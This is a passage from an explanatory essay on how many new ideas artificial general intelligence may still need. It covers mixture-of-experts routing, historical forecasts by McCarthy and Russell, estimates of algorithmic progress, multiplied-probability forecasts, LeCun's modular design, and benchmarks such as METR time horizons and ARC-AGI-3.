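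The J-space has no direction for a concept that takes more than one token to write, so it probably only approximates the model's real workspace. Gurnee and colleagues also say they have not shown that the rest of the network consists of separate modules with specific jobs.

### Why "experts" are not modules

Some language models, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, are networks of separate blocks. Engineers call this design a mixture of experts, a name that suggests each block has its own subject, such as law or chemistry.

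At each layer, a small part of the network called a router scores the experts for the current token and sends the token to those with the highest scores. The router learns to do this during training, together with the rest of the network, and nobody assigns subjects to the experts. Developers usually train the router to use all the experts about equally, because the experts often sit on different processors and an idle processor wastes money. This discourages a division by subject, since some subjects are far more common than others. Each word in a sentence about chess may pass through different experts, and each expert performs only one step of the computation.

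Mixtral, which the French company Mistral released in 2023, has 32 layers with eight experts each, and each layer uses two of its experts for every token. Mistral's researchers found that biology abstracts and philosophy papers used much the same experts, and that the choice of experts depended more on syntax, such as the indentation in computer code. Other models with more and smaller experts have shown clearer specialization by subject, but their experts are still far from self-contained modules.

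Counting experts is no easier than counting features. Mixtral has eight experts if we count as its makers do, or 256 if we count each layer separately. Each layer uses two of its eight experts for a given token, and there are 28 such pairs, so a token can take about 10^46 different routes through the 32 layers.

### Many parts, a few mechanisms, or both?

A feature is much smaller than one of komponisto's narrow AI systems. Booking a flight, for instance, would involve features for dates, cities, prices and politeness, most of which the model also uses for other things. A model with millions of features therefore does not contain millions of komponisto's components.

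Still, komponisto was right to expect a capable system to contain a lot of specialised material. Anthropic's researchers found features for particular people, places and kinds of computer code, whatever the size of the dictionary, and nobody had designed any of these features. Those who expected general mechanisms were also partly right, since the same machinery for addition or opposites works in many contexts.

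The workspace suggests how the two fit together. It somewhat resembles the shared pool of information that Barrett proposed as a link between mental modules. However, it formed during training, and the processes around it may not be modules.

Removing the contents of the shared workspace most damages the model's ability to draw conclusions from new combinations of facts. If that ability is what makes a system general, the workspace matters far more than its size suggests. But it holds only about 25 words at a time, so knowledge such as the fact that spiders have eight legs has to come from elsewhere in the network.

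## How many new ideas were thought to be missing?

Researchers who think existing systems lack something essential have tried to estimate how many discoveries are still needed. Carmack bet that fewer than six insights were missing. John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence in 1955, gave several different estimates over the next fifty years.

### McCarthy's Einsteins

McCarthy organised a summer workshop on AI at Dartmouth College in 1956. In *Oral History of John McCarthy* (Nilsson, 2007), he recalled thinking that a lot of smart people could make substantial progress in one summer, which turned out to be very optimistic. According to his New York Times obituary (Markoff, 2011), the goal of the laboratory he founded at Stanford in the 1960s was to create a working AI system within a decade.

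By 1972 McCarthy estimated that human-level AI was between five and five hundred years away. He thought the field had not yet identified all its main problems and needed at least one stroke of genius. Human-level AI might follow within a few years if one was enough, but it could take centuries if many discoveries had to come one after another.

McCarthy's best-known estimate is a joke, known from at least two second-hand versions. In Markoff's version, a thinking machine would take 1.8 Einsteins and a tenth of the resources of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, dates the remark to 1978 and gives 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects. That is three times the resources and almost five times as many physicists as in Markoff's version. One of McCarthy's favourite sayings was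 "Do the arithmetic or be doomed to talk nonsense", so the decimal points were presumably part of the joke.

McCarthy's estimate of the money needed can be checked, unlike his estimate of the number of Einsteins. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or more than $30 billion at today's prices, so the fraction McCarthy specified comes to between $3 billion and $10 billion. The largest AI companies now spend more than that in a year.

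In 2007 McCarthy no longer offered a number. He told Nilsson that human-level AI needs new ideas and that nobody knows when someone will have them. He had also several times seen somebody point out that existing methods had not produced human-level intelligence, conclude that their own idea must be better, raise money, and then fail as well. His example was connectionism, the study of neural networks.

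McCarthy considered logic fundamental and spent decades trying to express common-sense knowledge and reasoning in it. He wrote two papers on a way to express non-monotonic reasoning in mathematical logic. In this kind of reasoning, people draw conclusions from partial information and withdraw them when they learn more. For example, someone who hears that Tweety is a bird assumes that Tweety can fly, then drops the assumption on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Language models handle such examples easily, although nobody built McCarthy's logic into them. An idea thought to be missing can therefore become unnecessary before anyone finds it, so the accuracy of a count of missing ideas depends on guessing correctly which approach will work.

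### Russell's "several breakthroughs"

In getAbstract's 2019 interview *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, said that human-level AI was several breakthroughs away, but that breakthroughs can happen overnight. For example, on 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said it was impossible to extract energy from atoms, and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

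Szilard's idea came overnight, but he did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction. Chemists in Berlin did not discover that uranium splits until the end of 1938, and the first reactor ran in December 1942. Rutherford's claim was therefore not proved wrong in practice until nine years and at least two discoveries later. Someone counting the ideas still needed in 1933 would probably have left out the second discovery, because nobody suspected that an atom could split like this.

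Russell was more specific about AI than the word "several" suggests. His book *Human Compatible*, also from 2019, discusses four areas that need conceptual breakthroughs:

- understanding language and having common sense
- building up concepts and theories over time, as science does
- discovering useful high-level actions, such as "get a visa", that make long plans manageable
- managing one's own thinking, by deciding what is worth thinking about

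Language models have since made enormous progress in the first area and a good deal in the third. But in February 2026 Russell still thought AGI was several major breakthroughs away, according to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview. He described the current approach as "fundamentally impoverished" and argued that scaling had let the industry ignore its limits.

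Russell may believe that language models only seem to understand language, in which case he would still consider every idea on his list missing. He may also have found new gaps as the old ones closed. That could be fair, because people often notice what a system lacks only after it has improved, just as film-makers found computer-generated faces convincing until they saw better ones. But if the count stays at "several" whatever the systems can do, it doesn't measure progress. Russell has written that breakthroughs leading to general-purpose AI are much harder to predict than the progress of existing methods.

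### What is one idea?

Issawiki's *List of breakthroughs plausibly needed for AGI* suggests looking through reference works such as *The MIT Encyclopedia of the Cognitive Sciences* and past successes such as Judea Pearl's work on causality to try to estimate how many insights of that kind an AGI would need.

The page quotes a passage that treats Bayes nets, which Pearl developed in the 1980s, as a typical deep insight. A Bayes net is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, such as from "rain" and "sprinkler" to "wet grass". Each item has a small table showing how likely it is given its direct causes. Without the diagram, a program that reasons about thirty items, each either true or false, needs a probability for each of the 2^30 combinations, or about a billion numbers. If no item has more than three direct causes, the net needs at most 30 × 2^3 = 240 numbers.

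Bayes nets greatly reduce the number of probabilities a system has to store, but it is hard to say how many ideas they required. They rely on probability theory, which is centuries old, on a rule for reading from a diagram which facts are irrelevant to each other, and on methods for calculating quickly with tables of probabilities. A historian could count one idea or several. The ideas in the transformer are just as hard to count, though people now remember it as one idea because it has one name. Its 2017 design used attention, a way of bringing in information from other words that dates from 2014, and two techniques from 2015 and 2016 that make deep networks trainable. The new step was to rely on attention instead of older methods that read text in order.

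People usually estimate the number of missing ideas by counting unsolved problems, because future ideas do not have names yet. But the two numbers can be very different. Translation, summarising, answering questions and writing programs were separate research fields with their own methods until one idea, predicting the next token on a large scale, improved all of them. A single problem such as "memory", however, may need many ideas.

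*10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post from the time of GPT-4, argues that evolution sets an upper limit on how hard the missing ideas can be, since random mutation found a general reasoner that fits in a skull and runs on about ten watts. The author thinks most of the steps that matter for human intelligence probably took only the last few million years, which would weaken the objection that evolution had an enormous number of trials. The argument is about effort, so it is compatible with two missing ideas or two hundred.

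### A few large improvements or many small ones

The computation saved by new methods is a better-defined measure of past progress than the number of new ideas. A method that reaches the same prediction error with half the computation counts as a factor of two. By one estimate, improved methods reduced the computation needed to train a language model by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which ideas were responsible for the progress. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period, and found that these reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of ten. From other published work, they estimated that the remaining innovations reduced it by less than another factor of ten. Together these explain a factor of less than 100, which leaves a factor of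 at least 220 unexplained.

They then compared transformers of several sizes with LSTMs, the older networks that read text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. To see why this matters, suppose that an LSTM's error falls as C^−a when it uses C units of computation, and a transformer's falls as C^−b, with b larger than a. To match a transformer that used C units, the LSTM needs C^(b/a) units, so the transformer saves a factor of

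C^(b/a − 1).

As an illustration, if b were 1.2 times a, the saving would be 16-fold at a million units and 250-fold at a trillion. Using their own measurements and estimates from the literature, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of 6,930, most of which came from the switch to the transformer.

This result supports the view that a few large ideas matter more than many small ones. It also means that an idea's size, even in this unit, depends on how much computation is used. The transformer was a useful improvement at the scale of the early experiments, and it became revolutionary because companies later used vastly more computation. One of the missing insights may already be published but seem unimpressive because nobody has tried it at a large enough scale.

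The result is limited, however, because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from small experiments to much larger models, and the period they studied ends before developers made heavy use of reinforcement learning on difficult tasks. Computation saved is also a poor measure of an idea that makes something newly possible, since the old method may never reach the same result with any amount of computation. And many small improvements still add up. Within months, they cut the cost of training *nanochat* to about a sixth without replacing the transformer.

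### Multiplying the steps

If several things are still missing, one way to forecast is to estimate the chance of achieving each and multiply. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker. Sanders worked at OpenAI but was not writing on its behalf.

Under the contest's demanding definition of AGI, an AI system had to learn nearly all valuable tasks quickly and perform them at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to require large-scale use by 2043. The judges' own estimates ranged from about 10 to 45 per cent. Each probability in the table is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded.

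| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| Find a way for AGIs to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Bring the running cost below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Produce cheap, capable robots in quantity | 60% | 2.3% |
| Massively expand production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| Avoid derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.7% |
| Avoid delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.7% |
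| Avoid derailment by war | 70% | 0.5% |
| Avoid derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.4% |
| Avoid derailment by severe depressions | 95% | 0.4% |

Only the first two steps concern missing ideas about software. Even these two sceptics gave a 24 per cent chance, for both together, that people would discover how to build the software within twenty years. The remaining steps, which lower the overall estimate further, concern hardware, robots and politics. An AGI that does most intellectual tasks but is expensive and has no body would not meet their definition, though it would meet a less demanding one.

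The lowest figure is for running cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second. They thought current hardware was about 100,000 times less efficient than the brain and would improve at most a hundredfold, which leaves a thousandfold gap unless an AGI needs much less computation than a brain. But estimates of the brain's computation vary enormously. In a 2020 report, also for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, a figure that would eliminate the gap.

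The method itself has a problem, because it can produce a tiny total even if nobody is very pessimistic about any single step. Ten steps with a 60 per cent chance each give a total of 0.6^10, or 0.6 per cent. At 90 per cent each, the total is still only 35 per cent.

The overall probability can also depend on how finely the forecaster divides the work. If a step with a 60 per cent chance is split in two, each half should get about 77 per cent, so that the product stays the same. A forecaster who splits ten such steps but finds each half about as doubtful as the whole, and so gives it 60 per cent again, will reduce the product from 0.6 per cent to less than 0.01 per cent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe their own forecast as about seven events in one place and list ten in another. They keep the product the same, but a less careful forecaster might not.

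Correlation matters even more. Suppose ten research problems may all yield to one general method, and there is an even chance that the method works. If it works, each problem has a 95 per cent chance of being solved. If it doesn't, each has 25 per cent. Every problem then has a 60 per cent chance when considered alone, but the chance of solving all ten is

½ × 0.95^10 + ½ × 0.25^10 ≈ 30 per cent,

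which is fifty times the 0.6 per cent that simple multiplication gives. A forecaster can still multiply in this case, but has to use the right conditional probabilities. These start at 60 per cent, rise to 80 for the second problem and 90 for the third, and then approach 95, because each success is evidence that the general method works.

Having more than one way to complete a step also raises the overall chance of success. If each of ten steps can be completed in two independent ways, and each way has a 60 per cent chance of working, each step has an 84 per cent chance of success and all ten together have a 17 per cent chance.

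Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated these objections. They wrote that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and asked whether theirs was fair. They argued that they did not need to add up separate routes because their steps are generic, and "Invent the algorithms" covers every possible algorithm. They said they had accounted for correlation by using conditional probabilities throughout. For example, they assumed that a world on its way to transformative AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than ours. They also assumed higher risks of war and regulation in that world, since rival countries might feel threatened by an AGI and workers would fear for their jobs.

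The first answer is convincing. The second depends on how much an early AGI would help with the remaining steps. A country with software as able as a good engineer, even at $1,000 an hour, could use it to develop cheaper chips and better robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered this and were pessimistic, because the energy efficiency of chips is close to limits set by semiconductor physics. Someone who thinks an AGI could overcome those limits with better algorithms will give the third, fourth and fifth steps much higher probabilities. Raising those three to 80 per cent each would bring the total to about 5 per cent, which is still low because of war and regulation.

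Later systems have tested the second step most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reasoned that people take years to learn many skills by trial and error, so a machine that learns in the same order at the same speed would take years too. They thought rapid learning would need new ways of simulating tasks or practising many at once. Developers now do both for work on computers, where DeepSeek runs millions of isolated workspaces at once. These methods are much harder to apply to surgery or plumbing, because attempts in the physical world can't easily be sped up or copied.

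### Lists of what is missing

A list of missing abilities avoids the problem of counting ideas, and later systems can be checked against it item by item. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed one of the best-known designs in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). It has six modules:

1. Perception estimates the present state of the world.
2. A world model predicts what will happen next and fills in what the senses miss.
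3. A cost module scores how bad each predicted state would be, partly from built-in drives and partly from what it has learned.
4. An actor proposes sequences of actions.
5. Short-term memory holds the current, past and predicted states.
6. A configurator adjusts the other five for the task at hand.

The system chooses its actions by simulating a sequence of them in its world model and adding up the predicted cost. It adjusts the sequence until the cost is low, carries out the first step, and observes the scene again. LeCun thought the world model was the hardest part. Most details of a scene are unpredictable, such as how each leaf on a tree will move, so he wanted the model to predict an abstract summary of the future instead of every pixel.

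Only some of LeCun's six modules needed new ideas. Good perception networks existed in 2022, but the world model and the configurator needed much new research. Language models have since acquired some of the modules' functions without having separate modules for them. The program that runs the model as an agent keeps a record of what has happened, instructions in the prompt adapt the model to the task, and the model can write down several plans and compare them. LeCun's supporters can reply that a plan in words is a poor substitute for predicting how a stack of plates will fall. In 2025 his colleagues at Meta trained a model of the kind he wanted on more than a million hours of video and used it to plan simple movements of a robot arm. This showed that the approach can work, but at a level far below a person's.

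Sceptics of scaling have also listed six unsolved research problems, and some claimed that language models had made no progress on any of them. By 2026, that claim no longer held for several of the problems.

| Problem | What systems do in 2026 | What people still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Planning in nested steps | Complete some software tasks that take a skilled person many hours | Whether this extends to projects of months with no clear test of success |
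| Continual learning | Keep notes and reread them, while their parameters stay fixed between releases | Whether notes can replace learning |
| Learning from video | Answer questions about video and generate it | Whether they learn how objects behave, or mainly how they look |
| Learning from little data | Pick up many new tasks from a few examples in the prompt | Whether this works for ideas unlike anything in training |
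| Generalisation | Solve many puzzles and games they have not met before | How far the ability extends beyond things resembling the training material |
| Reliability | Check their own work and correct many errors | Whether the remaining errors are rare enough for unsupervised work |

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has the best measurements of planning. It measures how long a task can be, based on the time a skilled person needs, for a model to complete it in 50% of attempts. This was about an hour for a leading model of early 2025 and at least 16 hours for one evaluated in March 2026. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that its tests cannot reliably measure beyond 16 hours.

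Reliability is a separate item because most jobs need a system that finishes more than half the time. A system that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time will complete a thousand-step project without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. The ability to notice and repair mistakes therefore matters more than a slightly lower error rate.

Continual learning is probably the most disputed item. A new employee is of little use on the first day but knows the job well after a year, whereas a model with fixed parameters starts every task with broad knowledge but no experience of the job. Developers give it notes and a growing record of the work so far. Some think this is enough, since people also rely on notes and manuals. Others object that nobody learns to play the violin by reading notes about their earlier lessons. The disagreement affects any count of missing ideas, because the first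 group thinks ordinary programming can solve the problem and the second thinks it requires new science.

### Scoring generality

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) tried to replace such arguments with a numerical score. They define an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten domains based on a long-established theory of human intelligence, adapt tests for each domain, and score each out of ten.

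| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 100 | 27 | 57 |

The total rose by 30 points in about two and a half years, and GPT-5 is now more than a year old. But the gains were too uneven to justify extending that trend. Five of the ten domains gained four points or more each, while the score for storing long-term memories stayed at zero, so a system could score 90 in total and still forget everything it did the day before.

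Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this, and compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest part. They also warn that developers can hide a weakness behind a strength, for instance by giving a model a very long record to reread instead of a memory. The domains are weighted equally for convenience. Memory deserves more than a tenth of the total if it is essential to most jobs, but may deserve less if an agent program can supply it from outside. The domains also come from research on how people differ, which may largely miss abilities that almost everybody has.

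A reader of *10 quick takes about AGI* gave a shorter list, calling GPT-4 an AGI "without memory, executive function, or sensory systems". According to the scores of Hendrycks and colleagues, later models have gained considerable hearing and some vision, but have progressed least on memory.

### What ARC-AGI-3 leaves open

Tests of unfamiliar problems come closest to the "new tasks" in most definitions of AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation publishes a series of these tests. In the first set, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. These puzzles are easy for people and were very hard for AI systems for years, but leading models now solve nearly all of them. The third set, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal.

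When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the highest score by a leading model was 0.50 per cent, although people can solve every game in it. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the agent program it uses to compare models from different companies. With another harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent.

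OpenAI closed most of the gap in six months, which needs explaining if some deep idea was missing in March. OpenAI may have found such an idea and not published it, or it may have needed only more training of a known kind, perhaps on similar games. The difference between the two harnesses is easier to interpret. The model's parameters were the same in both, so the 37-percentage-point difference came from ordinary software around the model. For these games, at least, much of what looked like a missing ability was difficulty keeping track of what had happened.

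OpenAI says that Astra saturates the test, but the foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. François Chollet, who designed the first set of puzzles, wrote in 2024 that AGI will be here when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, no single score can show that a system is AGI, because someone may always think of another test. But each time a system masters a set of tasks, sceptics have to find a new one that most people can manage and the system cannot.
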